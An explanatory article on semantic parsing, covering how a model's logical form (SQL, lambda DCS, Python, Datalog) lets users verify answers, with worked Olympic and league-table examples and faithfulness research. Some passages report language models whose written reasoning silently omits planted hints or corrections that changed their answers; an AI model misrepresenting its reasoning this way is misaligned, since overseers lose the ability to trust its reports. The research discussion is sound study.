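# Checking an AI system's answer by inspecting the logical form that produced it

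## How a question becomes a logical form and then an answer

Many programs that answer questions about data work in two stages. First, a neural model translates a question in ordinary language into a short formal expression, such as a database query or a few lines of Python. Then conventional software runs that expression on the data and returns the result. The expression is called the *logical form*, and the study of translating language into logical forms is called semantic parsing. Nobody can explain in much detail how a large neural model arrives at its output, but the logical form is text that a person can read. If it expresses what the question meant, the person has a reason to trust the answer without understanding the model. The strength of that reason depends on whether people can actually understand the form and notice when it is wrong.

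### One question, worked through

Take the question "Greece held its last Olympics in what year?", put to a table of Olympic Games. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, use it to introduce a system that explains queries to people who cannot read them. Here is their table in shortened form, without the middle rows and with the columns rearranged:

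| Year | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Athens | Greece |
| 1900 | Paris | France |
| … | … | … |
| 2004 | Athens | Greece |
| 2008 | Beijing | China |
| 2012 | London | UK |
| 2016 | Rio de Janeiro | Brazil |

A correct logical form for the question is `max(R[Year].Country.Greece)`. The notation is lambda DCS (lambda dependency-based compositional semantics), a compact query language built around sets. It is easiest to read from the inside out:

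| Expression | Meaning | Result on this table |
|---|---|---|
| `Greece` | the cells that contain "Greece" | two cells |
| `Country.Greece` | the rows where Country is Greece | the rows for 1896 and 2004 |
| `R[Year].Country.Greece` | the Year values in those rows | 1896, 2004 |
| `max(R[Year].Country.Greece)` | the largest of those values | 2004 |

The R stands for "reverse". In lambda DCS, a column is a relation from a value to the rows containing it, and the dot applies that relation, so `Country.Greece` gives the two rows containing "Greece". The next step goes from those rows to their years, so R reverses the Year column.

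The same request in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is `SELECT MAX(Year) FROM Games WHERE Country = 'Greece'`. Neither version contains the answer, 2004, which a machine produces only by running the form on the table.

### The general scheme

Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, describes all such systems with four letters. An utterance x arrives in a context c. The system maps x to a logical form z, and running z in c gives the answer y:

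y = ⟦z⟧_c

The double brackets mean "the denotation of", which is the result of evaluating the expression. In the Olympic example, x is the question, c is the table, z is `max(R[Year].Country.Greece)` and y is 2004. The *context* can be a table, a database or any other set of facts. The *executor* is the deterministic program that computes ⟦z⟧_c, such as a database engine, a Python interpreter or a logic solver.

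The subscript c matters because the same z can give different answers on different data. If z is run on a copy of the table that stops at the year 2000, the result is 1896, though z is still the right translation of the question. Liang takes this separation between a question's meaning and its answer from formal semantics, the branch of logic and linguistics that treats meaning mathematically. A person can understand "What is the largest prime less than 10?" without working out that the answer is 7, and a system can likewise settle what a question means before it consults any data. Formal semantics also supplies the principle of compositionality, by which the denotation of a whole expression depends on the denotations of its parts. This is why the Olympic form could be evaluated one piece at a time.

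Besides the executor, Liang's framework has four components. A grammar generates candidate derivations, which are ways of building a logical form from the words of the question. A statistical model gives each derivation a probability, and a parser searches for the probable ones. A learner adjusts the model's parameters to fit a set of training examples. Learning sometimes changes the grammar's rules too, but it does not change the executor.

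A toy grammar in Liang's article illustrates this division. One rule translates "largest" as max, and a nonsense rule translates it as min. The score of a derivation is the sum of the weights of the rules it uses, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. With a weight of +1 on the max rule, −1 on the min rule and zero on the others, the correct reading has probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁻¹), about 0.88, and the wrong one about 0.12. Training can lower the probability of the wrong reading, but a learned translator always has some chance of choosing a wrong form, and the executor will run it just as it would a correct one. If a parser made the same mistake with "last" in the Olympic question, the executor would return 1896 without reporting an error.

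In most current systems a single neural network, the *proposing model*, does the work of the grammar, the model and the parser. Its behaviour comes from training, and nobody can fully explain it. The executor is software that people wrote, and it always returns the same answer for the same form and context.

### From hand-written rules to language models

The two-stage design is much older than neural networks. Language-understanding systems used logical forms from the 1960s on. LUNAR answered questions about moon rocks, and SHRDLU took questions and commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. Warren and Pereira's 1982 paper *An Efficient Easily Adaptable System for Interpreting Natural Language Queries* described Chat-80, which answered questions about world geography, most of them in well under a second. Chat-80 translated English into logic, rearranged the logic into an efficient program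 in the language Prolog, and ran the program. Warren and Pereira summarize these steps as "What does the question mean?", "How shall I answer it?" and "What is the answer?". "Which birds migrate?" became `answer(X) <= bird(X) & migrates(X)`, meaning "X is an answer if X is a bird and X migrates". People had written the translation rules too, so no stage of Chat-80 was opaque. But Warren and Pereira accepted that users would have to learn a restricted subset of English, and hand-written rules proved hard to extend beyond small domains.

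Researchers then turned to training parsers on examples. Early training sets paired each question with a logical form that an annotator had written. Later ones gave only the answer, which is far easier to collect, so the parser had to infer the form. *Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries* (2016) describes how, by 2016, neural networks that convert one sequence of symbols into another had begun to displace parsers built on hand-engineered features. General-purpose language models then made a specialised parser optional. *Chatting with your ERP* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 proved surprisingly good at writing SQL from a prompt with few or no examples. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a method summarised in *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), can translate questions into Python or a logic language instead. These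 translations can still be wrong. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that the best published system wrote queries that returned the right result for 81.67% of test questions on BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 question–query pairs over 95 real databases.

### Faithful, plausible and verifiable

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that doing so is dangerous. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then writes one for each decision another model makes. Its explanations tend to be plausible, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful.

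An answer is *verifiable* for a given user if that user can establish its correctness from what the system shows. The idea comes from Fok and Weld (2023). *In Search of Verifiability* defines verification as the process of determining whether a candidate answer is correct.

The Olympic table shows how these properties differ. Suppose the proposing model writes `R[Year].Prev.City.Beijing`. The operator `Prev` steps up one row, so this form returns the year in the row above Beijing, which is 2004. The form faithfully shows the user where the number came from, but nobody would find it convincing, and it gives the user no grounds for thinking that 2004 answers the question. A user who saw only the number would not know how it was produced. Berant and colleagues make this point about the same table, noting that the system could have run any candidate query that yields 2004.

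Suppose a chatbot answers 2004 and adds that Athens hosted the Summer Games that year. The remark is true and plausible as an explanation, but it may have nothing to do with how the network produced the number.

Finally, suppose a system prints 2004 beside the full table with the two Greek rows marked, but nobody understands how it picked the number. The user can check the answer by looking down the Country column and finding no later Greek row. The answer is verifiable even though the system has given no faithful explanation. Fok and Weld make the same point with a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it reaches the exit, however the machine found it. They call faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation helps a person decide.

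Unlike faithfulness, verifiability depends on the user. `max(R[Year].Country.Greece)` is an equally faithful explanation for everyone, but only a reader who knows the notation can use it to check the answer. That reader must also be willing to take the table as given, because reading the form correctly establishes only that 2004 is right if the table is right.

The logical form is a faithful explanation of one stage only. It accounts for the step from form to answer and is silent on how the proposing model got from the question to the form. Within that limit it avoids a difficulty that Jacovi and Goldberg raise for explanations of neural models in general, which is that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information. A logical form does not approximate what the executor did, because it is the very text that the executor ran. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn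 against accepting a claim of built-in interpretability without a test. Here a test is available: anyone with the table and an interpreter can run the displayed form again and compare the results. (This would not catch an interface that displays one form and runs another, if both happen to give the same answer.)

The meaning of "faithful" varies somewhat. *Logic-LM* (2023) pairs a language model with logic solvers and describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. Under the definition above, the form faithfully explains the executor's answer even when the translation is wrong, in which case it accurately shows how the system answered a different question from the one the user asked.

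### How this differs from an answer with a written rationale

The more familiar kind of explanation from a language model is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out reasoning and then states an answer. This can look much like a logical form followed by its result, but the two differ in what the answer depends on.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe faithful reasoning as a path P → C → A, where the information that determines the answer (A) flows from the prompt (P) through the chain of thought (C). But the model still has access to the prompt when it produces the answer, so information can also flow directly from P to A, and the written reasoning may then misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Jia and colleagues set three conditions for faithful reasoning. The chain of thought should leave little uncertainty about the answer (H(A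 | C) is low). The prompt should add almost no information about the answer once the chain of thought is known (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0). And the answer should depend causally on the chain of thought.

The two-stage system meets the corresponding conditions by construction. The executor receives only z and c, not the question x. Since z and c determine y, the remaining uncertainty H(y | z, c) is zero. The information that x could add, I(x; y | z, c), cannot exceed this, so it is also zero. The answer also depends causally and directly on the logical form, since changing max to min changes the answer from 2004 to 1896.

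A model's answer does not have to follow from its written rationale the way an executor's answer follows from a logical form. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model calculates a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, the model may change its answer to 32 without mentioning the added line. The opposite failure also occurs. A model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, from which an executor would compute a perimeter of 33, but then uses 13 in the next step and reaches the right total without noting the correction.

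Models vary widely in how often their rationales leave out what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and ran them through 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites more favorable findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that individual steps were necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time for general-purpose models, but 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. A rationale can therefore be informative, but researchers have to measure whether the answer followed from it for each model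 and task.

The guarantee in the two-stage system also has limits. The model that proposes the form could arrive at 2004 internally and write `SELECT 2004`, which is legal SQL. The executor would return 2004, and the form would faithfully explain an answer produced without reading the table. Anyone who reads SQL could see this shortcut, but an error introduced after execution is harder to spot. *Logic-LM* ends by translating the solver's result into ordinary language, using either fixed rules or a language model. A language model can misstate the result, so a user who wants to rely on the executor needs to see its raw output as well as the translation.

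## Why checking the logical form can be enough

A person who can see the question, the logical form and the executor's raw output can work out whether the answer is right without knowing anything about the neural network. The argument needs three premises:

- Translation: the form means what the question means.
- Execution: the executor runs the form correctly, and the answer on the screen is its output.
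- Data: the context is accurate about whatever the question asks.

If all of them hold, the answer is right. To see why, write m(x, c) for the correct answer to question x on the supposition that the data in c are true and complete, and let w stand for the actual facts. The translation premise then amounts to ⟦z⟧_c′ = m(x, c′) for every table c′ on which the form could run, including the present one. The execution premise is y = ⟦z⟧_c, and the data premise is m(x, c) = m(x, w). Together they give

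y = ⟦z⟧_c = m(x, c) = m(x, w)

and the last term is the right answer to the question. The proposing model appears nowhere in this chain. It may have reached z by sound reasoning, by copying a similar query from its training data or by luck, and the conclusion is the same.

A user who finds a mistake in the logical form has lost a reason to believe the answer but has not shown it to be false, because a form with the wrong meaning sometimes returns the right answer. Similarly, Fok and Weld note that an illegal path through their maze does not show that no legal path exists.

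### Two queries that both return 2004

Berant and colleagues give an example of a wrong form with a right answer. The question asks for the last year in which a team belonged to the USL A-League, and the table lists the team's seasons. These are five of its rows, without the attendance figures:

| Year | League | Open Cup |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | USL A-League | Did not qualify |
| 2003 | USL A-League | Did not qualify |
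| 2004 | USL A-League | 4th Round |
| 2005 | USL First Division | 4th Round |
| 2006 | USL First Division | 3rd Round |

Two candidate queries return 2004. In the notation of the Olympic example, they are:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `max(R[Year].League.USL A-League)` | the latest year among the rows whose league is the USL A-League |
| `min(R[Year].argmax(Record, Open Cup))` | the earliest year among the rows with the highest Open Cup value |

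The cup query has nothing to do with the question. The team's best cup result in these rows is the 4th round, which it reached in 2004 and 2005, and the earlier of those years happens to be its last A-League season. Changing a single cell separates the two queries:

| Table | League query | Cup query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 2004 | 2004 | 2004 |
| 2005 league changed to USL A-League | 2005 | 2004 | 2005 |
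| 2003 cup result changed to 4th Round | 2004 | 2003 | 2004 |

A user can fully check the answer 2004 by reading down the League column, and on a table this small, reading the form adds little. But checking the answer establishes ⟦z⟧_c = m(x, c) for only one table c, and both queries pass that check. Reading the form can establish the equality for every table. This matters when the table has a million rows, because nobody can check the answer by eye, while the form stays the same length. It also matters when the user wants to reuse the query, because only a correct translation will keep returning correct results. Berant and colleagues give the example of someone who asks every day for the average price of the top five stocks on Wall Street.

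A *spurious form* returns the right answer on the present data but doesn't match the question's meaning. Training a parser on answers alone can reward such forms. Researchers can easily miss them because they normally score a text-to-SQL system by running its query and a human-written reference query on one test database and comparing the results. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that a query that omits the required condition "salary above 50,000" passes this test if everyone in the data earns more than that.

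In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) replaced the single test database with a search over all databases up to a fixed number of rows per table. Their tool expresses "these two queries give different results" as a logical formula and passes it to a solver. For example, if one query selects ids above 1 and the other selects ids above 2, a table with one row and an id of 2 is enough to distinguish them. When they applied this stricter test to ten systems on BIRD, measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%. The systems' errors don't account for the whole drop, because the human reference query was often wrong and some questions allowed both readings.

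### Who can check each premise

Most users can trust the execution premise. Engineers test database engines against specifications, many people use the same engine, and anyone with a copy of the data can rerun the form. An error is more likely to come from the reader, who may misunderstand how the engine will evaluate the text. One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where the codes `-` and `+-` mark results that are not abnormal. The reference query has the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which looks like "neither - nor +-". Klopfenstein and colleagues found that the engine treats the bare string `'+-'` as false, so the condition excludes only `-`.

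*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases. One query passes latitude and longitude to a function that expects longitude first. Several others give an end date that the engine treats as midnight at the start of that day, so the results omit almost everything that happened on the last day. The executor worked properly each time, but the translation premise failed, because a form means whatever the executor computes from it, even if a reader would understand it differently.

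The data premise is harder for a user to check. If someone had typed the wrong league into the 2005 row, the right form would return the wrong year, and nothing in the form or the output would show the error. Only someone who knows where the table came from, or who can compare it with another source, could notice. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) make the general point in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that an explanation can be entirely accurate about a model that is wrong about the world. The proposing model can also add its own facts to the form, such as the density of a pear in an example from *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), and the executor treats such a fact like any row in the database. A careful reader therefore looks for values that came from neither the question nor the data.

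That leaves translation, which the user has to judge. The audit by Jin and colleagues suggests that people often get this wrong. They examined two benchmarks in which annotators had paired questions with SQL queries. An AI agent probed each query against its database and reported suspected errors, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark with longer queries. BIRD's creators had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. The table gives each kind of error as a share of the faulty examples, some of which had more than one:

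| Mismatch | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and wording of the question | A range includes its end points where the question excludes them | 29.3% | 48.7% |
| Query and data or schema | The query finds people who edited a post instead of its owner | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Query and domain knowledge | "K-12", which includes kindergarten, stands for grades 1 to 12 | 10.7% | 11.8% |
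| Ambiguous question | Either of two columns could hold the "doctor's diagnosis" | 29.7% | 23.7% |

A reader with only the question and the form can catch a mismatch between the form and the question's wording, but catching the most common kind of error requires looking at the data. In one BIRD database, for instance, the records cover school districts as well as schools, and the `rtype` column distinguishes them. A query about schools that omits `rtype = 'S'` looks correct to anyone who does not know this, and the benchmark's own notes had labelled the column "unuseful".

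Errors in reference queries also distort scores such as the 81.67% reported for the best system on BIRD. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 sampled BIRD examples and retested 16 systems. One system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, and another's fell from 56% to 52%.

The audit probably makes translation look harder than it is for an ordinary user. It counts ambiguous questions as errors, along with some Spider examples whose only fault is an unstated formatting rule about quotation marks. The person who asks a question also usually knows what they meant, while an annotator has to guess. Klopfenstein and colleagues discuss a question about how many male patients with Behçet's disease did not stay in hospital. One query counts patients, another counts examinations, and both return 2 on the test database. The wording alone doesn't settle which query is right, but a hospital manager who wants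 to estimate workload could choose immediately if someone pointed out the difference.

### When explanations help people decide

The argument from the three premises fits a more general theory of explanation. Fok and Weld consider decisions in which an AI system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. The person and the system achieve *complementary performance* when they do better together than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce this only to the extent that they let the person verify the recommendation.

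In one of their calculations, an AI system classifies images correctly 10% of the time and a person named Avery is right 80% of the time. If the system's explanations let Avery recognise every correct recommendation, and Avery never accepts a wrong one, Avery can accept the correct ones and work out the rest alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Even a very inaccurate system then helps a little, because its mistakes only take up Avery's time.

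Fok and Weld cite 29 results from published experiments as evidence. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification and the team of person and AI did not outperform its better member. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced a prediction, for instance about a person's income or risk of reoffending. In five results, one involving mazes and four involving question answering, the explanation allowed verification and the team did better than either member alone. In the remaining three, the team did better than either member alone without verification, but it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score.

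The pattern is clear, but the evidence has weaknesses. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results, and the tasks differ in other ways besides verifiability. For example, nobody can be sure whether a defendant will reoffend, however good the explanation. None of the 29 results involved a database query or a program as the explanation, so applying the theory to logical forms is an extrapolation.

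Two examples that both use highlighting as the explanation make the theory easier to assess. A system that answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" can highlight the sentence that names Ulm, which settles the matter if the text comes from a trusted source (the data premise again). A system that judges whether a film review is positive can highlight the phrases that influenced it. But if the reviewer praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible, highlights on the praise make a wrong positive verdict look reasonable.

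People also seem to prefer material they can check. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI's advice was correct and whether or not they saw an explanation. What they considered useful, however, may not be what improved their decisions. Fok and Weld's idea has also reached product design. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* recommends such explanations to designers but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

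Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the theory. They measure the value of information by how much it would raise the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who uses everything available perfectly. Write R for that payoff, X for the facts of the case, Ŷ for the system's prediction and Z for an explanation that the system computes from X and Ŷ. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

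because Z contains nothing that X and Ŷ did not already contain. An explanation can therefore help only people who fail to extract all the information in front of them, and some ways of helping them have nothing to do with verification. A notice that the system is often wrong, identical for every case, could lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues conclude that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only insofar as the explanation directly reveals the true state of affairs.

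They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, although such highlights do not let anyone verify that a review is fake. Fok and Weld count this experiment as a failure because they require a person using the system to outperform both the person alone and the system alone. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

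The disagreement is smaller than it looks for logical forms. If the execution and data premises hold, a form with the same meaning as the question guarantees a right answer. This is close to the case in which Guo and colleagues accept that verifiability and usefulness coincide. Their ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from seeing a form, because it could answer any question from the table alone, but a form saves work for a person with limited time.

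### How far a logical form resembles a certificate

Fok and Weld compare verifiable explanations to certificates for NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these problems, but a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is deciding whether every point of a network can be given one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may take exponential time. The colouring serves as the certificate, and a program can check it by looking at each link once.

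Part of the comparison holds for logical forms. A program can confirm that z gives y on c by running z again, but it cannot confirm in the same way that z means x. Whether a colouring is correct depends only on the network and the colours, whereas nobody has a formal rule that settles what an English question means. A program that recognised correct translations without error could also be used to translate, by generating forms until it accepted one. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether even two formal queries are equivalent, which is why their search stops at a fixed table size.

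A correct checking program rejects every bad colouring, even from a careless or malicious source, so passing the check proves that a colouring is valid. Approval of a logical form depends on the judgement of the person reading it, who may be tired or may never have heard of the `rtype` column.

A logical form can help a user check an answer that depends on rows the answer doesn't show, as with questions containing "last", "most" or "how many". The executor has already compared all the rows, so the user only has to check that the form takes the maximum of the right values. A path through a maze is less helpful in this respect. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and a system that recommends the nearest. They conjecture that showing people the path to that exit would not help them much, because another exit might be closer, and that people would need to see the shortest path to each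 of the three.

Psychologists who study groups have asked when one member can convince the others of a correct answer. Fok and Weld cite four conditions from this work. The group must share a verbal or mathematical system, and that system must contain enough information for a solution. Members who could not find the solution must be able to recognise it, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. For logical forms, recognition is the most doubtful condition, because someone who could not have written the query has to be able to tell whether it is right.

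### Whether the explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld dismiss faithfulness only for a single isolated decision, and they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. They point out that the numerical weights of a large linear model are faithful but useless for checking an answer. If a person reaches a conclusion by intuition and constructs an argument for it afterwards, the argument is an unfaithful explanation of how they reached the conclusion, but it may still establish that conclusion.

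Other researchers regard faithfulness as part of what makes something an explanation. Lyu and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the "explanations" language models produce are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the output. Merry and colleagues include accuracy to the underlying model in their definition of "explainable". Lyu and colleagues worry especially about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. Such an explanation might lead a lawyer to trust a program that predicts reoffending even though the program is biased against a racial minority.

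The lawyer's case and the maze differ in whether the user can check the answer. Nobody can verify a prediction of reoffending when it is made, so the lawyer has to judge the process that produced it, and a false description of that process does harm. A person who follows a path to the exit of a maze can ignore how the path was found.

The user normally needs the displayed logical form to be the one that produced the answer, but does not need a faithful account of how the model got from the question to the form. The user checks the form and infers that the answer is right, and this inference fails if the answer came from somewhere else. Suppose an interface ran the cup query but displayed the league query, on the version of the table where the team stayed in the A-League in 2005. A careful reader would approve the displayed query and accept 2004, which is wrong. So calling faithfulness "largely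 irrelevant" goes too far for logical forms. The execution premise includes faithfulness from form to answer, and a user can do without it only by running the form again.

### What a checked form leaves unexplained

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque. BlueDot Impact, which offers a course on AI, notes that this leaves plenty of room for undetected errors or bad behaviour. A user who checks every form competently can catch many of these problems, at least in the answers at hand, but still does not know why the model chose a particular form. In the Behçet example, the query shows whether the system counted patients or examinations, but not whether the model considered the alternative.

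A correct logical form tells the user little about whether the model will write a correct form for a different question. The user can predict the new answer exactly if the data change and the form stays the same, but a new question requires the model to write a new form. For example, a correct query for the team's last A-League season is weak evidence about how the model would handle "the last year the team failed to qualify for the Open Cup".

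Explanations of a model's reasoning can supply some of this missing information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They gave 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each one's answer for a slightly different patient, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

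(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so even the best explanations removed only about a third of the errors. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

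A user therefore has to check each new form or have another reason to accept it. Fok and Weld consider it appropriate to accept a recommendation when the system is likely to do better than the person. In their example, the person is uncertain and has historically been right 60% of the time, while the AI is right 99.999% of the time. By that standard, someone who reads SQL badly may reasonably skip the check when the model that proposed the query has a strong record on similar questions. They are then trusting the model's record, and the argument from the three premises no longer supports the answer.

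## Deciding whether a task suits the split

The argument from the three premises needs a logical form that matches the question and data that the user trusts. It is only useful if checking the form takes less effort than checking the answer some other way. Fok and Weld describe a range of tasks from unverifiable to verifiable, and four questions help to place a task on it when a system works in two stages:

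- Statement: can a formal language express the request?
- Facts: does a context that the user trusts contain the facts on which the answer depends?
- Work: does the executor do the hard part?
- Checking: is the logical form easier to check than the answer?

The translation premise cannot hold if no formal language can express the request, and the user has no grounds for the data premise if the necessary facts are missing or doubtful. The questions about work and checking help decide whether the split is worth the trouble. For example, checking the query `SELECT 2004` is exactly as hard as checking the answer 2004.

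### The four kinds of task in Faithful Chain-of-Thought

In 2023, Lyu and colleagues tried the split on ten datasets that are varied enough to apply these questions to. Their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, used Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Given six to ten solved examples in its prompt, Codex wrote a program for each new question, with comments that broke the question into subquestions. For most tasks, the comments also noted which subquestions depended on others and cited support from the question's wording or outside knowledge. An executor then ran the program.

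In one problem, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time. Codex wrote `minutes_rob = 2 * 60` and `minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40`, which Python evaluates to 280 minutes. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model mixed up hours and minutes and answered 120. Comments in such programs make them easier to follow, but the method doesn't ensure that the comments match the code, so reading only the comments doesn't check the logical form.

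The table gives average accuracy in percent. PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) is a standard notation for describing available actions and the goal. Datalog is a logic language for querying facts.

| Task | Datasets | Formal language | Chain of thought | Program and executor | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | GSM8K, SVAMP, MultiArith, ASDiv, AQuA | Python | 71.9 | 76.3 | 4.4 |
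| Household planning | SayCan | PDDL | 87.4 | 89.3 | 1.9 |
| Multi-step questions | StrategyQA, Date Understanding, Sports Understanding | Datalog or Python | 77.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| Family relations | CLUTRR | Relational expressions | 40.8 | 58.9 | 18.1 |

These figures come from the February 2023 preprint. In the version Lyu and colleagues published that November, the chain-of-thought score for family relations is 48.5%, so the largest gain drops to 10.4 points.

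Family relations suit the split best. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent turns up later, and the model is asked how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes `relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son` and `relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = daughter`, and the executor applies a rule that the son of a daughter is a grandson. The story contains every fact, and a reader can check each line against one sentence. The executor handles more of the reasoning as the chain gets longer, and some test stories needed ten steps. Kinship terms can be ambiguous, however. The grandmother of someone's child may be that person's mother or mother-in-law, so a fixed rule can give the wrong relation. But the rules are the same for every story, so an expert only has to review them once.

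School word problems fit fairly well. Python can express them, the question contains most of the facts, and the rest are usually common knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. Because the arithmetic is easy, the program helps the user mainly by laying out the steps. Most mistakes come from the wording. Lyu and colleagues inspected 100 wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. In 49 the model had generated a wrong subquestion, in 24 the code failed to answer its subquestion, and in 12 the model had misinterpreted a subtlety of the text. In one problem, a man would lose 1.25 pounds a week on one breakfast and gain 1.75 on another, and the task was to find the difference between the two outcomes after five weeks. The right answer is 5 × (1.25 + 1.75) = 15 pounds, but the program did not give the loss and the gain opposite signs, an error that a reader who understands the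 problem can spot.

In the planning task, someone who has spilled a coke asks a kitchen robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. The model writes the goal as `(and (at coke trash) (at sponge user))`, and a planner turns it into eight actions, beginning with `find(coke)`. The goal is better to check than the plan because it is shorter and closer to the request. It also shows that the model translated "something to clean with" as a sponge.

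Lyu and colleagues measured how much the executor contributed by having Codex write the program and then predict the result itself. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 21.5% on GSM8K, from 81.6% to 57.9% on Date Understanding and from 58.9% to 40.9% on family relations. On household planning it rose from 89.3% to 90.3%, one more correct plan out of 103. The planner added little there because the robot's world was so simple that each part of the goal led almost directly to a few actions.

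Results vary most on multi-step questions. Date Understanding asks, for example, for tomorrow's date if yesterday was April 30, 2021. The question supplies the facts and a Python library does the calendar arithmetic, and accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.8%. StrategyQA asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which require facts about when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. The executor only compares the dates, and accuracy fell from 73.2% to 63.0%. Part of this loss was unrelated to whether the task suits the split. Codex had probably seen little Datalog in training, and 29% of the StrategyQA errors that Lyu and colleagues examined involved syntax.

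A high score doesn't show that users can check the answers. The system got 99.1% right on Sports Understanding, where the task is to judge whether statements such as "Lebron James hit the turnaround jumper" are plausible. That depends on knowing the player's sport, which the question doesn't state.

### A sound program with unchecked facts

One of the examples that Lyu and colleagues use to illustrate their method is the question "Would a pear sink in water?" Codex first states two densities in its comments and then writes them as facts in Datalog:

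| Line of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Has_density("pear", 0.6).` | a pear has a density of 0.6 g/cm³ |
| `Has_density("water", 1).` | water has a density of 1 g/cm³ |
| `Answer() :- Has_density("pear", density1), Has_density("water", density2), density1 > density2.` | the answer is yes if the pear is denser than the water |

The executor finds that the pear's density, 0.6, is not greater than water's, 1, and returns "No". The comparison is right, and so is the rule that an object sinks if it is denser than water. But the model supplied both densities from memory. If it had written 1.2 for the pear, the executor would have returned "Yes", and a user who checked only the logic would not have caught the error.

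The example passes on statement, since Datalog can express the request. It fails on facts, because no trusted context contains the densities, and on work, because comparing two numbers is the easy part. It also fails on checking, because a user can approve the program only by already knowing that pears are less dense than water, and then the program isn't needed. The program still helps a little by showing which facts to look up. The user doesn't need to confirm the exact pear density of 0.6, since any value up to 1 gives the same answer.

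Taking the density rows from a reference table that the user trusts could fix the example. The model would then write only the rule, and the user would need to check only that. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about executors in general. They provide evidence only about what their formal specification covers, and it doesn't cover a search that missed the relevant facts.

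Missing facts also make spurious forms more likely. Lyu and colleagues asked people with programming experience to judge programs that had produced right answers. The judges considered 92.0% of the programs for word problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA. One StrategyQA program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but it listed Pakistan, Afghanistan and India as countries in Pakistan. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so a program containing a false fact often gives the right answer by luck.

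### Whether running the program still improves accuracy
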